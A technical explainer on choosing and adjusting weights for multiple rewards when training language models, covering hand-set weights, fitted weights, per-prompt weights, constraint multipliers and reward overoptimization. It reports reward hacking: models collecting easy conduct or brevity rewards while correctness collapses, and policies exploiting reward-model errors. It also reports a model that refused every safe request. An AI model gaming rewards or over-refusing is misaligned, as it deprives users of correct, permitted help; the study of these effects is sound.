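| System | Correct answer | Format | Main other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HEAR Who Said What* | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 each for the transcript, the number of speakers and their order |
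| *SVR* | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 for readiness to stop; penalties of 0.8 for overconfidence, 0.5 for spoiling a correct answer, 0.5 for cut-off text and 0.3 for repeated failure |

Both systems give a correct answer a weight of 1 and most other things a round fraction of that, which suggests that people chose the numbers by judgment. If every term in the first system runs from 0 to 1, the four terms other than correctness can add at most 1.7 to the score. A wrong answer with full marks on those four terms therefore scores higher than a right answer with zero on them, which scores 1. The designers would need a weight above 1.7 on correctness to make every right answer beat every wrong one.

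*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training a tool-using agent, describes a weighted reward that went wrong. The reward added a correctness term with a weight of 1 to four terms for the agent's conduct, such as keeping costs down and avoiding redundant steps. Training on this sum produced better conduct than training on correctness alone. But the conduct terms were often easier to earn, so the model could collect reward from them while neglecting correctness.

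With dozens of terms, nobody can check every combination. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, lists 34 components in 16 groups. The group weights add up to 1, so raising one lowers the share of all the others. The designers reduce the credit for content when an output is much too short, rather than adding a penalty for short outputs, because a penalty could give an empty output a higher reward than one with half the page. A team can catch mistakes like this before training by writing some bad responses and computing their total rewards.

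Weights set by hand need no preference data. They reflect the engineers' own preferences, or what the engineers believe users want.

### Searching on a benchmark

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, chose the weights by search rather than by judgment. Their company, NVIDIA, hired about 1,000 annotators in the United States to rate responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes, and the researchers trained reward models to predict the ratings. They then searched for the weights that best separated chosen from rejected responses in RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts with one of each per prompt. This kind of search takes little compute, because the reward model scores each response only once and the same scores can be reused to test many sets of weights.

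| Attribute | Weights for the 70-billion-parameter reward model | Weights for the 340-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

The weight on helpfulness is more than twice as high for one model as for the other, although both learned from the same ratings. One likely reason is that helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in the data, so moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the ranking. This makes the individual weights a poor guide to how much each attribute matters. Coherence also matters less than its weight suggests, because its ratings have about half the standard deviation of the other two. A difference of one standard deviation in coherence adds 0.29 to the total, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness and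 1.02 for correctness.

The search has two weaknesses. First, Wang and colleagues chose the weights on RewardBench and also report their reward models' accuracy on it, so those figures, 88.8% and 92.0%, may be slightly too high. The effect is probably small, because they chose only five weights using almost 3,000 pairs. Second, ranking existing responses is a different task from training a model to write new ones. The researchers trained a language model with PPO on the weighted sum of the first three attributes, using the smaller reward model's weights. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, rose from 7.96 to 8.13, but its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 0.60 to 0.56. They suspect it fell because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions. They don't report runs with other weights, so the experiment can't show whether the best weights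 for ranking are also the best for training.

In this procedure, the annotators determine what each attribute means, but RewardBench's labels for which response in each pair is better determine the attributes' relative weights.

### Fitting weights to rankings

A team that has its own rankings can fit the weights to them instead. Suppose judges compare three pairs of responses, and each response has a helpfulness score and a safety score. Let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety.

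| Preferred response | Other response | Difference | The weighted sum agrees if |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.8) | (+0.4, −0.4) | w > 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.9) | (0.6, 0.2) | (−0.3, +0.7) | w < 0.7 |
| (0.8, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.8) | (+0.2, −0.3) | w > 0.6 |

In the last row, for example, 0.2w has to exceed 0.3(1 − w). Any w between 0.6 and 0.7 reproduces all three rankings, but the choice within that range still matters. In the three-response example with a KL penalty, raising w from 0.6 to 0.7 cut average safety from 0.15 to 0.04. To narrow the range, the team needs pairs of responses that get almost equal scores under the current weights. A pair in which one response is better on both objectives doesn't help, because every positive weighting ranks the two responses the same way.

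A common way to pick one set of weights is to minimize the hinge loss:

$$L(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\; 1 - \mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{r}_i^{\text{better}} - \mathbf{r}_i^{\text{worse}})\big)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the preferred response leads by at least 1. In this example, the smallest weights that bring the loss to zero are 20 for helpfulness and 10 for safety, which corresponds to a w of 0.67. Their size comes from the required lead of 1, which is arbitrary. Using these weights unscaled in a run with a KL penalty would make the penalty 30 times weaker, relative to the rewards, than if the weights added up to 1.

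Some rankings don't fit any sensible weights. If the judges prefer response c, the partial answer, to both the full answer a and the refusal b, then w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. The hinge loss can still reach zero, but only with negative weights, such as −5 on each objective, which would reward bad responses. If the software doesn't allow negative weights, the loss is lowest when both weights are zero. Anyone who fits weights should therefore check the signs of the weights as well as the loss.

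### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used the hinge loss at OpenAI to add safety to a reward model that measured only helpfulness. The total reward for a response y to a prompt x is

$$R(x,y) = R_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) + \sum_{k} w_k\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a feature of the response. Most features are a language-model grader's estimate of the probability that a statement about the response is true, such as that the response contains judgmental language. Five more features give the probability that the response falls into each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the model should comply, refuse firmly or decline with empathy. The size of the fitted weights matters here because helpfulness has a fixed weight of 1, so their size sets the strength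 of the rules relative to helpfulness.

The rankings come from written rules instead of human judges. When the model should refuse, a brief apology and refusal ranks above a judgmental refusal, and both rank above a response with disallowed content. A language model wrote the responses to be ranked, four of varying quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. The researchers labeled only 518 responses by hand, to improve the grader's instructions. Fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. Before any reinforcement learning, the team can test the total reward on held-out prompts by counting how often a flawed response outscores the ideal one.

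Human evaluators compared the resulting model with two alternatives:

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety data added | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

This comparison tests the whole method. To test the weights themselves, Mu and colleagues also trained smaller models with hand-set weights. These weights fell in equal steps from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one. In another run, they were ten times as large.

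| Weights | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| By hand, from −1 to 1 | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| By hand, from −10 to 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

(The original table appears to swap the headings of the first two results, so the order here follows the paper's text.) The fitted weights led to the best refusals and the fewest unnecessary refusals, but also to the most unsafe content. The runs also differ in that the hand-set weights apply only to the five classes, while the fitted weights use all the features.

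The method depends on the grader. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the next largest only 75%. *ENCORE* (2025), which combines scores for many safety rules, explains what errors do to fitted weights. It uses the standard loss for comparisons instead of the hinge loss, and the slope of that loss with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_i D_i\,\big(r_k(A_i) - r_k(B_i)\big)$$

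where $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two responses in pair i, and the size of $D_i$ grows with how badly the current total predicts the judges' choice. If a rule's scores are almost random, the terms mostly cancel and the rule gets little weight. A low fitted weight may therefore mean that the grader measures an important quality badly. And if no pair differs on some objective, every term is zero and the data contain no information about its weight.

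The comparisons also need to include the mistakes that training should discourage. When Mu and colleagues first trained a reward model on human safety data, too few of the examples ranked an unnecessary refusal low, and the resulting language model refused every safe request in the test set. Fitting a weight to comparisons with the same gap could cause the same problem.

The fitted weights encode the preferences of whoever wrote the rules, and the helpfulness term adds those of the human annotators. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already agreed on a policy and do not specify how they should reach that agreement.

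### Letting a network pick weights for each prompt

A fixed set of weights gives each reward the same importance whether the prompt is a mathematics question or a request for dangerous advice. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights depend on the prompt. Their reward model, ArmoRM, has 8 billion parameters and scores a response in three steps.

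1. It predicts ratings for 19 objectives, such as correctness, safety and the readability of code. It learned these from eight datasets, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
2. It subtracts a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others. The researchers chose the multiples so that the corrected ratings no longer correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset.
3. A small network with three hidden layers reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The weighted sum of the corrected ratings is the final score.

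The second step is necessary because most of the ratings rise with verbosity, and a sum with non-negative weights would have the same bias. The researchers trained the small network on roughly a million ranked pairs from ten datasets, keeping the rest of the model fixed. They also trained a single multiplier for the final score, so the weights can add up to 1 however consistent the judges are.

ArmoRM's weights don't depend on the response, so it still ranks the responses to any one prompt by an ordinary weighted sum. If helpfulness and safety were its only objectives, response c would score lower than at least one of a and b, whatever weights the network produced.

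On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0. The conventional reward model it started from, which is the same size, scored 83.6, and the 340-billion-parameter model from *HelpSteer2* scored 89.3. ArmoRM gained about 11 points over the conventional model on both reasoning and the harder chat questions. But Wang and colleagues don't report a test of fixed weights on the same 19 ratings, so it's unknown how much choosing weights for each prompt helped. The improvement could instead come from the detailed ratings, the additional data or the verbosity correction.

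Such a model is also harder to audit. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the internals of reward models, doesn't summarize ArmoRM's changing weights, because any single summary would mislead. It analyses either a plain average of the 19 objectives or each objective separately. A team that uses ArmoRM can record the weights for every prompt and check, for instance, that safety gets a high weight on risky requests. A dangerous request that reads like a mathematics problem could get a low weight on safety.

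The weights reflect the preferences of whoever ranked the pairs. About a third of the pairs come from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings by GPT-4, so the weights partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

### Asking users to compare outcomes

A more direct method is to show users two outcomes and infer their weights from what they choose. For the traffic signal from the first section, a setting of (−8, 7) means a delay of 8 minutes per vehicle and a safety score of 7. The user's weight on safety is v.

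| Choice offered | User picks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (−8, 7) or (−10, 9) | the safer setting | v > 0.50 |
| (−8, 7) or (−12, 9) | the faster setting | v < 0.67 |
| (−8, 7) or (−11, 9) | the safer setting | v > 0.60 |

After three answers, v must lie between 0.60 and 0.67, and the user never had to name a weight. If the software picks each pair to test a value near the middle of the remaining range, each answer cuts the range roughly in half. With more objectives, the software needs one such exchange rate for each objective after the first.

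People often answer inconsistently when two options are almost equally good. Questions about such options are also the most informative, so the software has to repeat them or allow for errors in the answers. The user's preferences may also be nonlinear. If the same user refuses three extra minutes to raise safety from 8 to 10, no fixed weights fit all the answers.

These weights reflect the preferences of the users who answered. If users disagree, the developers have to decide how to combine their answers, and averaging two users' very different weights may suit neither of them.

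### What comparisons can identify

In the traffic example, the software is given the delay and safety of each option and only has to find the weight. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) covers the harder case in which the software must also learn the rewards from comparisons. An expert sees two courses of action and says that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable because each is better on some objective. The researchers assume that the probability of each answer depends on the sum and the standard deviation of the differences between the two courses of action across all objectives. A large sum makes a clear preference likely, and a large standard deviation makes "incomparable" likely.

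They prove that, with sufficiently varied data, the answers identify the sum of the objectives but don't fully identify the separate objectives. With two objectives, the data don't determine which is which or exactly how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well.

Suppose that one response beats another by 3 on helpfulness and ties with it on safety and brevity, so the differences are (3, 0, 0). Differences of (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum, 3, and the same standard deviation, √2, so the expert would give each answer with the same probability. In fact, one can replace every objective by twice the average of all three minus that objective, and no amount of comparison data will show the change. A system that learned this altered version and put all its weight on "helpfulness" would really be maximizing

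$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\,\text{helpfulness} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{safety} + \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{brevity}$$

Equal weights avoid the problem, because the sum of the three objectives stays the same. Drago and colleagues prove that weights close enough to equal still lead to Pareto-optimal policies, but that with three or more objectives, more extreme weights may not. The theorem applies to their model of how experts answer, but they conjecture that four kinds of answer impose a similar limit in general.

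Ordinary overall preferences, with no "incomparable" answer, reveal even less. They depend only on the weighted total, which stays the same if a reward is doubled and its weight is halved. A team that wants separate objectives and meaningful weights can ask two kinds of question. Asking which response is safer, or which is more helpful, helps to determine each reward. Asking which response is better overall shows how much of one reward people would trade for another.

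### Why changing a weight may do little

Even when the weights express the preference correctly, changing them can be a poor way to adjust behavior. Liu and colleagues tested this in their mathematics experiment, where the model earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the weight on correctness fixed at 1 and tried four weights on length. They then repeated the runs with a conditional length reward, which the model earned only if its answer was also correct. The table shows how many answers exceeded the limit on AIME, a difficult competition test, compared with 85.6% before training.

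| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

With the ordinary length reward, halving the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 made almost no difference, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. For GRPO, halving the weight changed the result from 2.1% to 2.3%, a difference of about one answer in 480 (30 problems, each answered 16 times).

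Liu and colleagues attribute this to writing a shorter answer being much easier than solving a competition problem, so the model learns to shorten its answers first, whatever the weights. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness fell at first.

A simple calculation suggests why the final result also barely depends on the weight. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability p if it keeps the answer short and with a higher probability q if it writes a long one. With a weight of w on length, a short answer earns p + w on average and a long one earns q. The long answer is better only if

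$$q - p > w$$

At a weight of 1, a long answer never has a higher expected reward than a short one. At 0.5, it does only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Few problems are likely to meet that condition, so lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 rarely changes the best choice. At 0.25, a gain of more than 25 points is enough, so a long answer is the best choice for more problems.

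The conditional reward changes this calculation. A short answer now earns p(1 + w) on average, so a long one is better if

$$\frac{q}{p} > 1 + w$$

Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time with a short answer and 50% with a long one. Under the ordinary reward, the gain of 20 points is too small to justify the long answer at any of the four weights. Under the conditional reward, the ratio of the two success rates, 1.67, is large enough to justify the long answer at weights of 0.25 and 0.5, but not at 0.75 or 1. Conditioning the reward therefore makes the choice of weight matter on hard problems, where a long answer can greatly improve a small chance of success.

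The results partly agree with this. With GRPO, each reduction in the conditional weight led to more long answers, and AIME accuracy rose from 53.3% to 56.8%. With GDPO, almost all of the increase in long answers came as the weight fell from 1.0 to 0.75, and accuracy was 57.7% at both ends of the range. The calculation fits GDPO less well because GDPO normalizes each reward separately, which changes the effective weights from problem to problem.

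A team can use the same calculation before training. It samples short and long answers to a few hundred problems, measures how much the extra length helps on each, and finds which weights would change the best choice on a useful number of problems. The estimate holds only for the model at that point. As the model learns during training to solve more problems with short answers, long answers help less, and the same weight on length then leads to fewer long answers.

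## Watching each reward during training and adjusting the weights

The best weight can change during training because the model keeps changing, and this is hard to detect from the weighted sum alone. With two weights of 0.5, a gain of 0.3 in brevity and a loss of 0.2 in accuracy raise the total by 0.05, so a team that plots only the total sees progress and misses the drop in accuracy. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) call this pattern cross-objective interference and derive a rule for predicting which objectives the next update will improve.

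### The covariance law

Suppose a model gives response y with probability p(y), and write s(y) for the weighted sum of that response's rewards. A training step that raises the average of s while staying close to the current model changes the probabilities to

$$p^{+}(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\eta s(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\, e^{\eta s(y')}}$$

where η is the step size. This is the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the current model as the reference and 1/η in place of β. When η is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to 1 + ηs, and the formula becomes

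$$p^{+}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \mathbb{E}[s])\big]$$

Multiplying both sides by the reward $r_m(y)$ and adding up over all responses gives the change in that reward's average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^+}[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r_m] \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)$$

With many prompts, the change is η times the average of the per-prompt covariances. An objective improves if responses with a high total also tend to score well on it, and gets worse if they tend to score badly. Lu and Jiang prove a similar result for the clipped updates of GRPO and PPO if clipping removes only a small part of the update.

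For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into a part from the reward itself and a part from the others:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \mathrm{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{j \neq m} w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

Suppose the reward for a hard objective has variance 0.04 and covariance −0.03 with the reward for an easy one. With weights of 0.5 each, the hard reward's covariance with the weighted sum is 0.020 − 0.015 = +0.005, so the hard objective improves slowly. With 0.4 on the hard objective and 0.6 on the easy one, the covariance is 0.016 − 0.018 = −0.002, and the hard objective gets worse. The sign changes when the hard objective's weight is 3/7, or about 0.43.

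The total, s, rises in both cases. Multiplying each reward's covariance with s by that reward's weight and adding the results gives the variance of s, which can't be negative.

A falling reward may also be an intended result of the weights the designers chose. If a model gives the three example responses equally often, helpfulness and safety each have a variance of 0.169, and their covariance is −0.164. Each objective improves only if its weight is above 0.493, so almost any choice of weights makes one of them fall. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, safety has a covariance of −0.064 with the weighted sum, so it falls. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for those weights always gives the full answer, whose safety is zero.

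The covariance shrinks as the model puts more of its probability on one response. For two responses with probabilities p and 1 − p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in $r_m$ times the difference in s. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99. A covariance near zero can therefore mean that the model has mastered an objective or that it almost always gives the same bad response.

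### Nine algorithms on the same tasks

Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining objectives. Five combine the rewards: fixed equal weights, Lagrange multipliers, gradient-based weighting, PAMA, and smooth Chebyshev scalarization, which is nonlinear. The other four (MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO) compute a separate gradient for each objective and combine the gradients.

The main task was MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. The accuracy reward was given for a correct answer, the clarity reward for visible steps and a marked final answer, and the conciseness reward for a response shorter than the average of all responses so far in the run. The researchers counted interference when one objective fell from its peak by more than 15% of its range, and by more than the noise, while another improved.

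They trained three small models with each of the nine methods and with COVER, a method of their own. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of these runs used the two Qwen2.5 models, which have 1.5 billion parameters. The other used fixed weights on Qwen3-1.7B. Repeating the experiment with GRPO gave 21 of 30, again nearly all on the Qwen2.5 models. Other tasks showed similar declines under fixed equal weights:

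| Task | Objective that fell | What happened to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Accuracy, from a peak of 0.50 to 0.36 | Clarity reached 0.99; answers shrank from 989 to 113 tokens |
| MBPP (programming) | Share of programs that pass their tests, from 0.57 to 0.42 | Programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens |
| XSum (summaries) | Coverage of the reference summary, from 0.24 to 0.05 | Faithfulness rose from 0.16 to 0.79; summaries shrank from 44 to about 4 tokens |
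| IFEval (following instructions) | Helpfulness, measured by word count, down by 0.04 | The share of instructions followed rose by 0.19 |

Not every run had this problem. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.85 while clarity reached 1. Using a larger model didn't always prevent it. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 for Qwen3-8B.

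To test whether ordinary instability caused the decline, Lu and Jiang trained the Qwen2.5 base model on accuracy alone. Accuracy ended at 0.54, which was 0.06 below its peak. When they trained on all three rewards, it ended 0.14 below its peak, so most of that decline came from combining the objectives.

However, equal weights may simply favor the combined run's outcome. Its final scores for accuracy, clarity and conciseness average 0.77, compared with 0.67 for the accuracy-only run. The comparison is imperfect because each run measures conciseness against its own past responses. That moving standard also keeps rewarding shorter responses, however short they already are, which probably contributed to the four-token summaries. A fixed length limit would stop rewarding further cuts once responses met it.

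The covariance did not reliably predict which rewards would fall. On IFEval, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the sum on 42% of training prompts, and it fell. But accuracy on MATH-500 and the pass rate on MBPP also fell, despite having negative covariances on almost no prompts. Lu and Jiang explain that the law describes only one small step, but this can't fully explain the falls, because a positive covariance at every step predicts a rise at every step. The real updates must differ from the idealized one, perhaps because they are too large or because an update on one prompt changes the answers to others. Also, if all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, accuracy has zero covariance there, so the update does nothing to preserve it while the brevity reward favors shorter answers.

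The gradients of the three objectives mostly pointed in similar or unrelated directions, so looking for opposing gradients, a common check for conflict, would have missed the problem too.

To explain why the result depends on the model, the researchers look for conditions under which the following inequality holds:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \nabla V \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \kappa\,(V^{*} - V)$$

V is the average weighted sum, V\* is its best possible value and ∇V is its gradient. If κ is positive, the gradient can be zero only at the best value, so training can't stall elsewhere. In the formula for κ, κ increases with the odds p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model already gives the best response. The odds are about 0.01 when p is 1% and 1 when p is 50%. A model that rarely writes an answer that is correct, clear and short may therefore get stuck on answers that are only clear and short.

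This remains a hypothesis, because measuring κ in a large model takes too much computation. It also concerns the total reward, which can reach its best value while accuracy falls. Lu, Wang and colleagues found that shortening answers reduced accuracy in Llama 3.1 and Ministral models with 8 billion parameters. They suggest that these models lack the capacity to improve in both brevity and accuracy, or had little left to gain after pretraining.

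### COVER: raising a weight when the covariance is low

COVER keeps a moving average $\bar{c}_m$ of the covariance between each reward and the advantage that the update uses after clipping. When this average is below a target $c_m^{*}$, COVER raises the reward's weight:

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \exp\!\big(\eta_w \max(0,\; c_m^{*} - \bar{c}_m)\big)$$

It never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total. A positive target lets it act before the covariance turns negative. Lu and Jiang tried several targets for accuracy on MATH-500 with the Qwen2.5 base model, with three runs for each:

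| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Drop from peak | Conciseness | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 | 116 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 0.352 | 0.158 | 0.968 | 108 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 | 189 |

The covariance of accuracy normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. With such a target, COVER amounts to a schedule of gradual increases, and the result depends on when training stops. The researchers didn't compare it on this task with a fixed weight of 74% or a planned increase, so the gain from 0.358 to 0.435 may have little to do with the covariance signal.

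They made a similar comparison on IFEval, fixing the weights at COVER's averages. COVER followed more instructions than the fixed weights did (0.714 against 0.676) but scored lower on helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764).

COVER works best when an objective declines slowly. On MBPP it cut the drop in the pass rate from 0.141 to 0.090, but conciseness ended at 0.720 instead of 0.864. On XSum it was too slow to prevent the collapse in coverage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but higher targets gave erratic results. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective but weakens another. If every covariance meets its target, the weights stop changing and COVER maximizes an ordinary weighted sum with those weights.

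### Holding an objective at a threshold

Designers often find it easier to name an acceptable level of safety than an exchange rate between safety and helpfulness. They can then maximize one reward, $r_0$, while requiring the average of each other reward to reach a threshold $\theta_i$. The standard method gives each of those rewards a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_i$, which serves as its reward weight. The model trains on

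$$r_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i r_i$$

and after each batch the software updates the multipliers:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(\theta_i - \hat{v}_i)\big)$$

Here $\hat{v}_i$ is the measured average of reward i and α is a step size. If the safety reward averages 0.5 against a threshold of 0.6, and α is 0.1, its weight rises by 0.01. The weight falls once the average exceeds the threshold.

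In the three-response example, suppose the designers want as much helpfulness as possible with average safety of at least 0.4. With a uniform reference model and a β of 0.1, the multiplier settles at about 0.96, and helpfulness averages 0.59. The resulting policy is also the best one for a KL-penalized weighted sum with weights of 1 on helpfulness and 0.96 on safety, so a team that knew the safety weight beforehand could have used fixed weights. The formulas in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) confirm that this holds in general when there is a KL penalty.

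A team can also use them to estimate how strongly a reward responds to its multiplier. For a single prompt, each unit increase in λ raises average safety by the variance of safety divided by β. The variance at the solution is about 0.22, so raising λ by 0.01 raises average safety by about 0.02. In a test where the model chose between two stored responses to each prompt, the method maximized safety while requiring a helpfulness score of at least −0.647. Helpfulness rose from −0.887 to −0.648 on the training data and was −0.629 on held-out data.

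Without a KL penalty, the policy in the three-response example never settles. The best policy always gives the full answer when the multiplier is below 1 and always refuses when it is above 1, so the policy switches between these extremes as the multiplier oscillates around 1. Averaged over the whole run, the policies can satisfy the constraint even if the final policy does not.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) that standard theory guarantees convergence only for these averages. To steady the updates, they keep the multipliers within a fixed range, update them with little momentum, and measure violations from the rewards actually received instead of a network's predictions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*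 (2026) proposes a modified update for which the final policy itself converges.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of multipliers in language models. Workers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and the researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. The workers also labeled each response safe or unsafe, which let the researchers set the boundary between the two at a cost of zero. This makes zero a meaningful threshold, unlike the arbitrary zero of an ordinary reward model. During training, the multiplier is adjusted using a moving average of the cost.

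After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the model more helpful. These results reflect the whole procedure, which included new prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers.

Dai and colleagues also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective but worsened the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. The multiplier thus gave a better balance in one run than any of the seven fixed weights, though a weight between the tested values might have done as well.

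A threshold on average cost can be met even when some responses are unsafe. If three quarters of responses have a cost of −1 and the rest have a cost of +3, the average is zero, although a quarter are unsafe. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to be safe but chose the average because it was easier to train on. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that either require the safety limit to hold with high confidence or constrain the whole distribution of costs.

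*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) criticizes Safe RLHF as complex and unstable because the policy and the multiplier change at the same time. The multiplier may also fail to enforce the threshold within a training run. In Lu and Jiang's IFEval experiment, the model trained with the Lagrangian method followed the most instructions, but its conciseness ended at 0.58, below the threshold of 0.85.

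### When more reward stops helping

Rising reward curves can also be misleading, because a policy can raise its scores by exploiting a reward model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its judgments and tracked the gold score while optimizing against those models. As *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, the score used for training almost always keeps rising, but true quality improves only up to a point. Larger reward models and more data reduce the problem.

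When a team adds several reward models together, each may stop being useful at a different score. Moskovitz and colleagues use the term "proxy point" for the score beyond which further gains reduce quality. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured the overlap in wording with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the intent matched, for instance whether both replies asked a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of human judgment. When they trained on either reward alone, quality first rose and then fell. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores, and it peaked at a different pair of scores from the two proxy points found separately.

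A small model illustrates how correlation between the rewards can cause this. Suppose true quality depends on the scores x and y as

$$Q = x + y - \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2)$$

Quality is highest when both scores are 1. If the rewards are unrelated and a team trains only on x, quality peaks at x = 1. But if y rises half as fast as x, quality peaks at x = 1.2, because the rise in y makes up for the harm of pushing x past 1 until that point. Measuring each reward's proxy point in a separate run would then give (1.2, 1.2), which overshoots on both. If y instead falls half as fast as x rises, quality peaks at x = 0.4, which is much too early.

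Moskovitz and colleagues use the joint proxy point as a set of thresholds. Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each score to equal its threshold. The multipliers can be negative, so if a score overshoots, training pushes it back down.

This method did better than fixed weights picked from ten trial runs. It also stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did the separately measured proxy points. The evidence comes from one small model with two rewards, and finding the thresholds requires some access to a trusted measure of quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that the function bounding the multipliers made them respond too slowly, so it cut them off at −1 and 1 instead.

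### Weights that follow learning progress

Other methods have no threshold and move training effort towards objectives that still seem to be improving. Lu, Wang and colleagues propose two. Their hypervolume-guided method multiplies the weighted sum by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \mathrm{HV})$$

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds to that of the best ones so far. If it adds nothing, the factor is 0.5, and large improvements bring it close to 2. Because the ratios between the weights stay the same, the method still pursues the designers' original weighted sum, and with GRPO it can have an effect only through another part of the training goal, such as a KL penalty. In an algorithm that doesn't normalize rewards, the factor works like a change in the learning rate. With REINFORCE, an older algorithm, the method beat fixed weights on accuracy, length and clarity for two of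 three weightings, but with equal weights accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%.

In the first stage of their method, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization*, average the signal over several steps because one lucky result could otherwise distort it. They prove that this stage finds all supported trade-offs if it explores every direction of weights. But their formula also multiplies all rewards by the same factor, so a run with fixed weights explores only one direction. The second stage replaces the weighted sum with a ranking of responses by Pareto dominance.

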